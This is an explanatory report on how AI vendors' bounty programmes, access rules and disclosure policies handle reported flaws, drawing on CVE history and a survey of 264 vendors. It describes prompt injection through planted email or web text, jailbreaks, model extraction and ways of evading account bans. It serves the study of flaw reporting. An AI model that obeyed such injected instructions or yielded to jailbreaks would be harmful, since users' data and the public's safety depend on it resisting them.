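# How AI companies' differing access tiers, moderation and disclosure rules affect vulnerability reporting

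## How security flaws are reported, and why AI models complicate it

In vulnerability reporting, people who find a security flaw in a product tell whoever can fix it, usually before telling anyone else. Software companies and security researchers worked out the conventions for this over more than three decades. Companies that build AI models have adopted those conventions unevenly. They differ on who may use which models, what testing will get an account blocked, which flaws they want reported, and what the finder may publish afterwards. These differences matter most to third-party researchers, who test a system without being employed or contracted by its developer.

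"Flaw" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary software security. It covers any reportable fault in an AI system, from a security hole that lets a stranger read someone's files to a chatbot giving dangerous advice. The reporting process developed to handle faults like the security hole.

### One bug, from discovery to public notice

curl is a free program and code library for moving data across networks, and many other products contain it. In 2023 Jay Satiro found a serious bug in how it handled a certain kind of proxy, a go-between server. Given an overlong host name and a slow enough proxy, curl could copy the name into a stretch of memory too small to hold it, and the surplus spilled into the memory next door. Attackers can sometimes use a spill like that to take over a program.

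Satiro submitted his report (raysatiro, *curl*, 2023) on 30 September through HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for software makers. He also analysed the bug and wrote the patch. The curl project rated the severity "high" and announced that a fix was coming, but held back the details. The announcement alone prompted alarmed headlines, which curl's maintainer, Stenberg, thought overstated (weekly note, 13 October 2023). On 11 October the project released a corrected version and published the full explanation in Stenberg's *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023). The new version returns an error when a host name is too long, and a dedicated test now covers the case. Satiro received $4,660, at the time the largest bounty paid for a curl bug, and the project received another $1,165.

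This took eleven days, which is quick, but the events followed the typical order. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Deployment is the slow part. IBM, whose products include curl's library, issued a bulletin about the bug in November 2023, and the HackerOne entry's list of related notices includes another IBM bulletin from April 2025.

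In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner bodies from the US, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain described how a vendor should handle vulnerability reports, in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The vendor should acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and keep it out of the customer-support queue, where staff may overlook it. Staff then triage reports by whether they are valid and how severe the flaw is. The vendor develops a fix and shares it with the finder, who can check that it works. Both sides keep the flaw secret under an embargo until publication, and they can renegotiate the embargo's length. CISA warns against long embargoes because an attacker may find the same flaw independently and because each additional party involved makes a leak more likely.

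The person who reports a flaw gets credit and often money. The vendor learns about a flaw its own staff missed and gets time to fix it before attackers can read about it. Research reviewed in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that bounties bring in more reports, often for less than a vendor would spend on in-house security work.

### Policies, coordinators and catalogue numbers

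Most vulnerability reporting follows a vulnerability disclosure policy, a published document in which a vendor tells outsiders what they may test, how to report flaws and what to expect in return. A programme that pays for valid reports is a bug bounty. Both define which flaws are in scope, meaning the vendor will accept reports about them, and which are not. Many also offer safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. CISA wants scope to be as wide as possible because attackers ignore such limits. It also advises vendors against blanket non-disclosure agreements and against "silent" fixes, which customers are less likely to install because they haven't been told what the update repairs.

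In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the affected companies first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Sometimes this requires an intermediary, a role the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has filled since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC relays reports when a vendor does not answer, when the finder and vendor are in conflict, or when a flaw affects too many companies for one person to contact. One of its working principles is to presume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw means well.

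Publicly known flaws get a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, so that two people discussing "the curl bug" can tell whether they mean the same one. The curl flaw Satiro reported is CVE-2023-38545. The non-profit MITRE leads the programme and delegates the numbering to other organisations, many of them vendors. The programme issued its first identifiers, about 1,500 of them, in 1999. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 for 2025.

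The people responsible for fixing security flaws can miss a real one if it has no CVE number. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that the US national vulnerability database admits only flaws with a CVE number, and that US civilian agencies read an order to patch "known" vulnerabilities as meaning the ones in that database. Commercial scanners also rely on these numbers, identifying a program's version and looking up the CVE numbers that match it.

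At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, participants described a surge of reports produced with AI tools, including duplicates and false positives. Reports about AI models enter the same queues when a vendor has no separate channel for them.

### Three kinds of flaw in AI products

Some security flaws in AI products are conventional software bugs. TensorFlow, a widely used library for building machine-learning systems, has had buffer overflows much like curl's. Spring and colleagues note that the existing process handles these without trouble, because each bug sits in particular lines of code, in particular versions, and has a CVE number.

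Other flaws expose the model itself to attack. Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise a message, and a line in the message tells the assistant to end every summary with a pancake recipe. If the recipe appears, the assistant has fallen for a prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content that a model reads make it act against its user's wishes. A hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox would do harm. Another attack is model extraction, which means copying a model by using its answers. For example, a student could send a house-price model the details of thousands of invented houses and fit a copy to the answers. Spring and colleagues report that, in special cases, attackers can rebuild a model almost exactly just by querying it.

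The remaining kind is harmful output. For example, a pupil might find a wording that gets a rude limerick out of a children's homework helper that its developer trained never to swear. No data has leaked and the service is still running, but the wording is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give output its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak is much more serious because it works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Harmful output can also occur without an attacker, as when a model invents facts or treats patients of different races differently.

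The distinctions between these categories are unclear. Piao and colleagues classify jailbreaks, like prompt injection, as attacks on the model, and count only the resulting text as a problem with the product's features. How a report is classified can determine whether a company accepts it.

### Where the software process strains

A vendor validates a report by reproducing the fault. curl's overflow followed from its code once particular conditions were met, whereas a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a bad output turns up in one run out of fifty, a triager who tries ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it, and would need roughly 150 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The same output would appear about 20,000 times in a million such requests, so a vendor may fail to reproduce a flaw that users encounter often. Longpre and Appel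 propose in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that finders report how often the output appears across relevant prompts. That would help, but it adds work for finders, who have to run the test many times.

Repair is harder still. Security staff distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code, from a mitigation, which only reduces the harm, and many model flaws have no faulty line to remove. *CWE 1427*, the prompt injection entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (a catalogue of recurring types of weakness), explains that language models treat all instructions as legitimate and often cannot tell which ones are malicious. A developer can retrain the model or add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Either may make the flaw rarer without eliminating it. OpenAI has given this as a reason for keeping such issues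 out of its bounty programme, and Google has said that fully mitigating jailbreaks may be infeasible, according to Piao and colleagues.

This also complicates the embargo. With curl, it was safe to discuss the flaw publicly once the fix was released. Without a fix, someone has to choose a disclosure date, and the finder and the developer have different reasons for their choice. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* acknowledges that in AI it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

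Some prompt injections do fit the process. GitLab, which makes a platform for software development, handled one in the ordinary way. The record at CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists the affected versions and the releases that fix the flaw, and includes GitLab's thanks to the finder. GitLab could do this because the flaw was in its own product, which was built around a model. The example is less encouraging for people who find a fault in a model itself. According to the CVE Board's meeting minutes, however, a CVE working group on AI takes the view that most issues arise in applications of models.

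One flaw may also affect many developers. This happens in ordinary software when products share code, as IBM's bulletins show, but there the curl project could write one correction for everybody to install. A transferable flaw, which affects models from more than one developer, may have no common source to correct. Each company has to devise its own mitigation at its own pace, and the first to publish may expose the rest. Longpre and Appel say that researchers often report to a single developer and overlook the others. Someone who gets a bad answer from a shopping app may also not know whose model produced it.

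In 2020, Spring and colleagues tested how well the usual process for handling security flaws fits machine learning. They took a real CERT/CC notice about a weakness common to image and text classifiers trained by the standard method, and treated it as a CVE candidate. They could not identify a vendor, because nobody owns the training method. They also could not put a limit on the possible damage, because the same method might be used in a photo sorter or a car. The weakness scored 10.0 on the usual ten-point severity scale, which they took as a sign that the scale was unsuitable. They also expected conflict over disclosure, because machine-learning researchers tended to publish attacks without warning anyone first.

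### Are AI vulnerabilities special?

People who work on disclosure have drawn two conclusions from this. One camp judges a flaw only by the security property it breaks, such as the confidentiality of data or the integrity of a system. If a command leaks customer records, the vendor has a vulnerability, whether the command exploited a database or a language model. On this view, existing policies need at most to be extended to more products. CERT/CC leans this way about the difficulties themselves, which it thinks AI shares with connected devices and other new systems.

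The other camp wants a process designed for AI. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes "Coordinated Flaw Disclosure", which would cover more than security flaws and ask for statistical evidence that a flaw is real. One reason for a process designed for AI is that a model's behaviour comes from patterns in data, not from rules a programmer wrote. Another is what people expect of models. Piao and colleagues point out that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct the spelling in an abusive letter, but people do expect something similar of a chatbot.

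The first camp seems right about conventional holes and prompt injections that leak data, because both the harm and the remedy of telling the vendor are familiar. Its view is much less helpful for harmful output. The rude limerick breaches no confidentiality, and whether it breaches anything else depends on what the developer promised. CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy", which a determined reader could stretch to cover a rule against swearing. The CVE rules that Spring and colleagues examined are looser still, since under them anything a product's owner considers a vulnerability is one. In practice, each developer decides for itself what counts as a vulnerability when it writes its scope list.

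The second camp has the stronger argument on procedure. Even someone who thinks prompt injection is like any other injection flaw has to decide how many failures count as proof, what counts as a repair and whom else to tell. Some institutions have begun to adapt. CERT/CC's parent institute set up a response team for AI security in 2023, and CERT/CC now also receives reports through a shared system called FLARE-AI.

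### Access, moderation and disclosure procedure

A developer's rules affect these steps at different points, and its access rules affect discovery. Anyone could download curl and examine its code, but most leading models run on their developers' own servers, and a developer may divide its users into access tiers, each with its own conditions, safeguards and permitted uses. Researchers cannot find a flaw in a model they cannot access, and may be unable to confirm that a flaw in one tier exists in another. Cost also limits who can look for flaws. At the CVE forum, Ken Williams of the technology company Broadcom said that researchers do not have equal access to the money and infrastructure needed for frontier cybersecurity models.

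Developers moderate the use of their models by blocking requests and suspending accounts, which affects what flaws researchers can find and what evidence they can report. To show that a model fails one time in fifty, a researcher has to send the same sort of bad request many times, which can look just like abuse to the developer. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) calls for protecting researchers from punitive account bans for this reason, and also from lawsuits.

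Once someone reports a flaw, the disclosure procedure determines whether it is in scope, who reads the report, how soon they answer, what they will do and when the finder may speak publicly. Longpre and Appel write that many companies offer only an email address, which gives finders no good way to track whether the flaw has been reproduced and fixed. In the Stanford HAI account, Longpre describes the two usual outcomes as a discreet email that disappears and a public shaming on social media, neither of which ensures that anyone fixes the problem.

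## What 264 vendors' published policies accept and exclude

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), by three researchers at the University of Edinburgh, is the widest survey so far of what AI companies let outsiders report. It covers 264 vendors. Vendors here include companies that build models and many that sell products with a model inside, such as the travel sites Tripadvisor and Skyscanner. The version for the 2026 USENIX Security conference is titled *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.

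### Choosing and reading the policies

Piao and colleagues chose companies from Gartner's product lists rather than relying on companies' own descriptions, because many companies advertise AI but use very little of it in their products. Gartner is a market research firm whose customers consult the lists when deciding what to buy. The selected lists cover nine categories, including model providers, coding assistants and data science platforms. Many companies appeared more than once, and merging the duplicates left 264. Small firms that build on another company's model are mostly missing. A preliminary look suggested that such firms rarely mention AI flaws, so the results probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

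The researchers then looked for each company's policy in the places a bug hunter would search: security.txt files (a standard place for websites to list a security contact), the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, search engines, and the company's own site. They found 168 policy documents. They may have missed a few channels, but anyone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

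The researchers sorted the text of the policies into 15 kinds of clause, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. In the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws, they picked out 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To check the labels, two researchers independently coded the same random sample of 100 passages. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.816, which is strong agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. One researcher coded the remaining passages alone.

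To trace the history of the 48 policies, they collected old versions from the Internet Archive and the bounty platforms' change logs. They also compared the policies with two outside collections. The first was 320 incidents involving the vendors they were studying, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures that relies heavily on press reports. The second was 260 papers on AI security from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024.

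### Who has a channel

Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting flaws. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy without payment, and another 21 companies offered only an email address or something similar. Piao and colleagues compare the 64% of AI vendors that have some kind of channel with the 72% of Fortune 100 companies that run a bounty. The gap is much wider for bounties alone, at 40% against 72%, though many of the AI vendors are young companies and none of the Fortune 100 is small.

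Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, against 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms. Model providers were also the most likely to mention AI flaws, at 48%. This helps someone who finds a flaw in a model directly, but much less so when the flaw turns up inside a product built on another company's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies selling such products either forward reports to the model's provider or say whose model they use.

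They divide the vendors into three groups by how they treat AI flaws:

- The 46 "proactive" vendors tell researchers where AI flaws should go. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain in some detail what they want. Skyscanner even supplies a sample query for people testing its product for bias. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, add AI products or the names of attacks to an existing list with little explanation. The other eight, which at the time included OpenAI, kept AI issues out of their reward programmes and offered a separate contact for them.
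- The 115 "silent" vendors have a channel but do not mention AI in their policies. For 49 of them, the bounty platform has added its own category for AI flaws. A finder can therefore label a report as a prompt injection without knowing whether the vendor wants it.
- The 103 "restrictive" vendors either have no channel or refuse AI reports.

The last label is misleading because 96 of the 103 vendors it covers are the ones with no channel for reporting any kind of flaw, so they have taken no position on AI. Only seven vendors explicitly exclude reports about AI, including Tripadvisor and the bank Nubank, which calls its exclusion temporary. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had nothing about AI in its policy but patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code.

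The 18% of vendors reported as mentioning AI risks is based on the 48 policies, but the grouping gives 53 vendors, or 20%, made up of 46 proactive vendors and seven that refuse AI reports. By either count, about four in five vendors publish nothing on whether they want reports of AI flaws.

### What the policies accept

Piao and colleagues found 140 places where a policy puts a particular kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. The table gives their counts, with percentages calculated from them.

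| Flaw, as the policy describes it | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Authentication | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 | 83% |
| Supply chain | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 | 80% |
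| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Policy violations | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Other | 3 | 4 | 43% |

Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data. An inference attack uses the model's behaviour to work out private information about that data. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the model misjudge it, such as a photo of a cat that a classifier labels as a toaster. Hallucination is when a model produces made-up information.

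The first six rows describe flaws by the security goal they break, and vendors accept these in 29 of 32 mentions. The next seven describe attacks on the model, which vendors accept in 40 of 58 mentions. The remaining rows concern what the product produces, and vendors accept these in 25 of 50 mentions.

The rows overlap, and a finder can use that. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email gets an assistant to reveal another customer's address. That is a prompt injection, which is excluded in four of its 14 mentions. It is also unauthorised access to data, which no policy in the table excludes. A report that opens with the leaked address has a better chance of being accepted than one that opens with the name of the technique. Jailbreaks do badly partly because they seldom have a consequence like this.

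These numbers are very small. Jailbreaks have 11 mentions, so at most 11 of the 264 vendors take a published position on them. If two of the eight refusals became acceptances, the share accepted would rise from 27% to 45%. For hallucination, changing one refusal to an acceptance would double the rate. The table is good evidence that vendors treat leaked data and jailbreaks differently, because none of the nine mentions of leaked data are refusals, while eight of the 11 mentions of jailbreaks are. It doesn't show how, for example, inference attacks rank against data poisoning.

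Some percentages in the paper's text also differ from those in its table. The paper gives the acceptance rate for harmful output as both 45% and 42%, and the rate for hallucination as both 17% and 14%. The counts match 45% and 14%.

### Why vendors leave flaws out

The most common reason, which eight vendors gave, was that a flaw had no demonstrable impact. Asana, which makes project-management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". Seven said the supposed attack was the model behaving as expected. Five said they could not reproduce such flaws reliably, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two, including OpenAI, said they had no direct way to fix them.

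Google has explained itself at more length than most. In a review of the first year of its bounty for generative AI, Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, gave three reasons for leaving out jailbreaks:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, so Google finds it hard to judge the harm to users.
- Google pays the first person to report a bug, and it is difficult to decide when two jailbreaks are the same one.
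- A model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and fully mitigating them may be infeasible.

The point about sessions is reasonable for the homework helper and its rude limerick, where only the person who asked sees the result. It is much weaker when a model explains how to make a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session. Duplicates are a real difficulty for anyone running a bounty, since ten people might submit ten wordings of one trick and each expect payment. But that is a reason not to pay on a first-come basis, and a company can accept a report without paying for it. Brown and Jaycox seem to have recognized some of this. They wrote that jailbreaks have real effects, that researchers kept asking Google to include them, and that the company planned grants for selected researchers to study them.

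In October 2025 Google opened a dedicated AI bug bounty that again excluded jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google encouraged people to report jailbreaks but said a reward programme was not the right format for them, and argued that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) dispute that last argument in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

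Peng, Michael and colleagues, from Anthropic, New York University and MATS, had tested a defence of this kind two years earlier in *Rapid Response* (2024). They used six known families of jailbreak and three models, each with a filter that screened incoming requests. They gave the defence one successful example from each family. A language model then wrote about a thousand imitations per family, and the researchers retrained the filter on these and harmless requests. Averaged across the models, attacks from the same families became more than 240 times less likely to succeed. Altered versions that the filter had not seen became more than 15 times less likely to succeed. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

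This is a good answer to the worry about infinite jailbreaks. There may be endless wordings, but if they fall into a manageable number of families, one report can be very valuable. Grouping them might also help with duplicates, since a programme could pay once per family. The result doesn't show that anyone can eliminate jailbreaks, and some of the altered attacks still got through. The researchers also wrote those alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep adjusting until something worked. The method also depends on someone noticing a successful jailbreak first, and an outside report would help with that.

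Google's reasons justify caution about paying for every jailbreak, but not having no proper way to receive a serious one. A company can choose something in between. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks from its current safety bounty but runs private campaigns on particular harms.

The Edinburgh study's title includes the phrase "abuse risks are often inherent to product features", which Piao and colleagues cite as a reason vendors give for excluding such risks. In Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, however, the phrase introduces a programme that accepts them. Google explains that a security hole needs a fix, whereas a feature open to abuse may need to stay switched on with better protection around it. It runs a separate channel for such problems, and its objection to jailbreaks is narrower than the title suggests.

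### What goes wrong in public

The incidents that reach the press differ from the flaws vendors ask for. Of the incidents involving vendors in the study, 41% concerned what the model produced (26% discrimination or toxic content, 15% misinformation), but Piao and colleagues count only 5% of vendors as accepting reports of such problems. Model theft and adversarial examples, which vendors usually welcome reports of, together made up less than 10% of incidents. Misinformation incidents most often involved OpenAI, whose policy at the time strictly excluded the content of model responses.

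Vendors may be protecting themselves first. Model extraction threatens a company's own property, which is the reason Google gives for wanting reports of it. A chatbot that insults someone mainly hurts that person rather than the vendor.

But the comparison is weak evidence. Journalists notice a chatbot that gives absurd legal advice, but they seldom hear about a leak that a vendor has fixed, and attackers who steal a model have no reason to announce it. The database therefore overstates how common visible failures are, perhaps by a lot. A bounty also may not be the right remedy for misinformation, since any user can produce a new example in a minute. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these problems, through dedicated safety reporting and monitoring of use, and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm. They don't go as far as saying that vendors should put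 all of them in scope.

Academic security research has a similar gap. More than half of the papers in the comparison studied attacks on models, such as poisoning, extraction and adversarial examples. This is partly because Piao and colleagues took the papers from security conferences and left out venues that publish work on bias or psychological harm.

### From 2018 to August 2025

Tripadvisor was the first vendor in the sample to mention AI in its policy, in December 2018, when it excluded its AI product. Asana was second, with a note that it would consider prompt injection reports. The paper dates this note to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Both dates look surprisingly early, since the paper also says that wide discussion of prompt injection began only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The date is worth checking before citing Asana as an early example.

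Piao and colleagues recorded 205 AI-related changes by 46 vendors. Three vendors made such changes in 2021–2022, seven in 2023 and at least 20 in 2024. More than 15 had made changes in 2025 by August, seven of them for the first time. Of all the changes, 38% concerned what a programme accepts and 19% concerned what it excludes. Vendors usually defined the scope first and worked out rewards later. Microsoft revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor.

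Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but vendors did not publicly invite reports of such attacks until 2023, when Google and Microsoft became the first to put them explicitly in scope. Before then, a vendor could still have accepted a report of a stolen model under its general rules, or dealt with the risk through its own testing.

Political pressure may have contributed to the change. The US government persuaded 15 AI companies to sign the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which they intended to keep until regulation covered the same issues, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to reward outsiders for responsibly disclosing weaknesses, by setting up bounties, contests or prizes or by adding AI systems to their existing bug bounties. Three of the nine most supportive vendors in the Edinburgh study say they follow frameworks of this kind.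 But many companies also rushed to add chatbots to their products in 2023, and the dates alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, gave each of the 16 signatories one point for having a bounty, contest or prize, and one for including AI systems in an existing bug bounty. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score on this commitment was 34.4%, one of the lowest of the eight commitments, and eight companies scored zero. These figures imply that three companies earned both points and five earned one.

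That scoring is a little harsh, because the commitment offered the two measures as alternatives. A company that did only one could fairly claim to have kept its promise, but would get half marks. If either measure is enough, eight of the 16 companies showed some evidence of keeping their promise, which is still a poor result for a public commitment to the White House. Elsewhere in the study, missing evidence may only mean that a company was being discreet, for instance about how it guards its models against theft. Discretion doesn't explain missing evidence of bounties, because they are no use unless people know about them.

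The check dates from the end of 2024, and some of these companies have since opened new programmes. But the broader trend has not been encouraging. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, had found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments.

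### Promises, and what happens to a report

Vendors whose policies mention AI flaws also tend to promise more to the people who report them. Of these policies, 65% address response times, compared with 31% of those that don't mention AI, and 67% offer safe harbour, compared with 18%. Covering AI is unlikely to be the reason, since companies with well-developed programmes are more likely to write about AI. Even where a policy offers safe harbour, Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that it may not clearly protect someone testing for jailbreaks if the policy also excludes jailbreaks.

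The promises vary widely. One vendor may commit to replying within 90 days, while another says only that it will reply as soon as possible. Guidance on publication is even less common, appearing in only 56% of the AI policies. Without it, a finder has to ask or guess when it is acceptable to go public.

Piao and colleagues found public reward information for AI flaws in only 33 bounty programmes. Twenty of these offered the same reward as for any other bug of equal severity. Nine offered more for AI flaws than for most conventional bugs and four offered less, but none offered more than its top rate for conventional bugs. Published rates give a fair idea of which reports a company wants, but not of how often it pays.

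The main weakness of any study of policies is that it can't show how companies handle the reports they receive. A company with an exemplary policy can leave reports unread for months, while one that lists only an email address may answer the same day. Ten vendors in the sample run private programmes whose scope only invited researchers can see. When a policy sends AI reports to a separate mailbox, outsiders can't tell who reads them. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that engineers may receive the ordinary bugs and data scientists the AI ones, and that someone should check whether this is so.

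Unusually, Google has published some results. Brown and Jaycox write that the company received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year and paid out over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, which is about the same rate as in Google's bounty programme overall. That is mildly reassuring, although the programme had already excluded the most awkward kind of report. The rate doesn't show how long the changes took or what happened to the other reports.

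Some of those probably failed at the first step because staff could not reproduce the fault. Brown and Jaycox say this sometimes happened even with a well-written report and a clear video.

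## Reporting channels at the leading AI developers

The largest AI developers treat ordinary security flaws much as other software companies do, paying outsiders who report serious ones. Their policies on jailbreaks vary more. OpenAI and Anthropic pay tens of thousands of dollars for a few jailbreaks but require those finders to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) don't pay for jailbreaks.

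### OpenAI's three bounties

OpenAI runs separate bounties for security flaws, safety flaws and biology jailbreaks.

The security bounty pays the most. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that since November a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT has earned up to $30,000, while the limit for an exceptional one remains $100,000 before bonuses. OpenAI pays extra for a good report because a reliable demonstration of the bug helps its engineers isolate and fix it. Under its CVE policy, OpenAI shares the flaw's CVE number with the finder, publishes confirmed flaws on a public page, and credits the finder by name or alias on request.

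OpenAI's safety bounty covers problems that could hurt someone but aren't security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. OpenAI (2026) opened it to the public in March. Many of the problems on its list involve agents, AI products that act for the user, for example by browsing the web. OpenAI accepts reports of text planted on a web page that can hijack someone's agent and make it leak their data, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. The company also accepts reports of model answers that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and of ways to evade account bans. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, reports that the top reward is $7,500.

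OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope, though its examples are mild, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat something anyone could find with a search engine. The company will consider flaws outside its list case by case if they lead directly to user harm and OpenAI could fix them with a discrete step. Some serious jailbreaks might qualify under that exception, but a finder couldn't count on it.

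OpenAI runs a private programme for reporting jailbreaks in biology. In July it made the programme permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if OpenAI accepts them.

The terms of the previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, indicate how demanding the test is. Participants had to find one prompt that, from a new chat, got answers to all five of OpenAI's biology questions without triggering its moderation. The first to succeed would win the full prize, and OpenAI could choose to pay something for a partial success. Someone who needed two prompts would not have met this requirement, although needing a second prompt would not deter someone trying to build a weapon. The NDA covered every prompt, answer, finding and communication.

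### Anthropic's biology and cyber programmes

Anthropic pays for ordinary security flaws through a public bounty. In its May 2026 policy, the company promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to tell anyone about a flaw until it gives written confirmation. It sets no deadline for giving that confirmation.

Anthropic is stricter with other companies. When it finds flaws in their software, it sets a deadline for publication. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the deadline for serious flaws will fall to 30 days in 2027. Anthropic is shortening it because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. People who report flaws to Anthropic could make the same argument for a deadline of their own.

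The security bounty excludes jailbreaks, but Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for some of them. To qualify, a jailbreak must be new and universal, and must get detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Researchers apply to join, and Anthropic gives those it accepts the questions and free access to a version of its most advanced model with the same safeguard classifiers as the public version.

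Participants also sign an NDA, which lets them say that the programme exists and that they are in it. Without Anthropic's consent, they may not reveal the questions, details of the safeguards, the names of other participants, or any jailbreak, even one the company has fixed. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely. Its staff set each reward using an internal rubric.

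In July 2026, Anthropic opened a very different programme for cyber jailbreaks, which get a model to help with hacking. It covers only Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who are critical of most of the industry's arrangements, praise this one. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Finders can report the same jailbreak to other developers, and can publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, but it has published a draft of its criteria for judging the severity of cyber jailbreaks, so finders can estimate the rating in advance.

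Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic wrote such different rules because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. The US government had suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over a reported cyber jailbreak, and Anthropic needed to show that it had a credible process. Quartz (2026) covered the plan for the new programme as the government lifted its restrictions.

Anthropic also stood to benefit from openness. In its own tests, it found that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found in the report. A company that wants to persuade officials that a jailbreak is minor needs outsiders who can examine the evidence and discuss it, and an NDA would make that harder.

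But the two subjects also differ. If a jailbroken model finds a hole in software, the software's owner can patch it, but no comparable fix can protect the public from a leaked recipe for a pathogen. Security researchers also have a long tradition of publishing what they find, and Anthropic cites the view that this helps defenders more than attackers.

The channels also differ in what participants receive. People in the biology programme see a confidential list of dangerous questions and sometimes test classifiers that the company hasn't launched. The programme grew out of similar testing. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of an unreleased system, working with researchers from a smaller round announced the previous August. An NDA is a normal requirement for testing an unreleased product.

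There are decent reasons to keep the questions and working prompts secret, but they don't explain why a participant needs permission to say, a year after the fix, that she found a universal jailbreak and that the company took four months to block it. A lack of pressure seems to explain that restriction better, since nothing has yet forced Anthropic to reconsider its terms for biology.

Anthropic also accepts reports of biology jailbreaks outside its biology bounty. In January 2026 its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page offered a form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information on biological threats, and did not mention an application or an NDA. The company also takes jailbreak reports by email, though its security bounty policy and its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* give different addresses for them.

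### Google, SpaceXAI and routes through third parties

Google has a dedicated bounty for AI flaws, which lists more kinds of flaws than OpenAI's. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a June 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes what Google pays for: attacks that make its AI take harmful actions or leak a user's private data, theft of a model's confidential parameters, and attacks that cross from one account to another. For example, someone might send a victim a calendar invitation that makes the victim's assistant do something the victim never asked for. Rewards go up to $20,000, depending on the type of flaw and the importance of the product.

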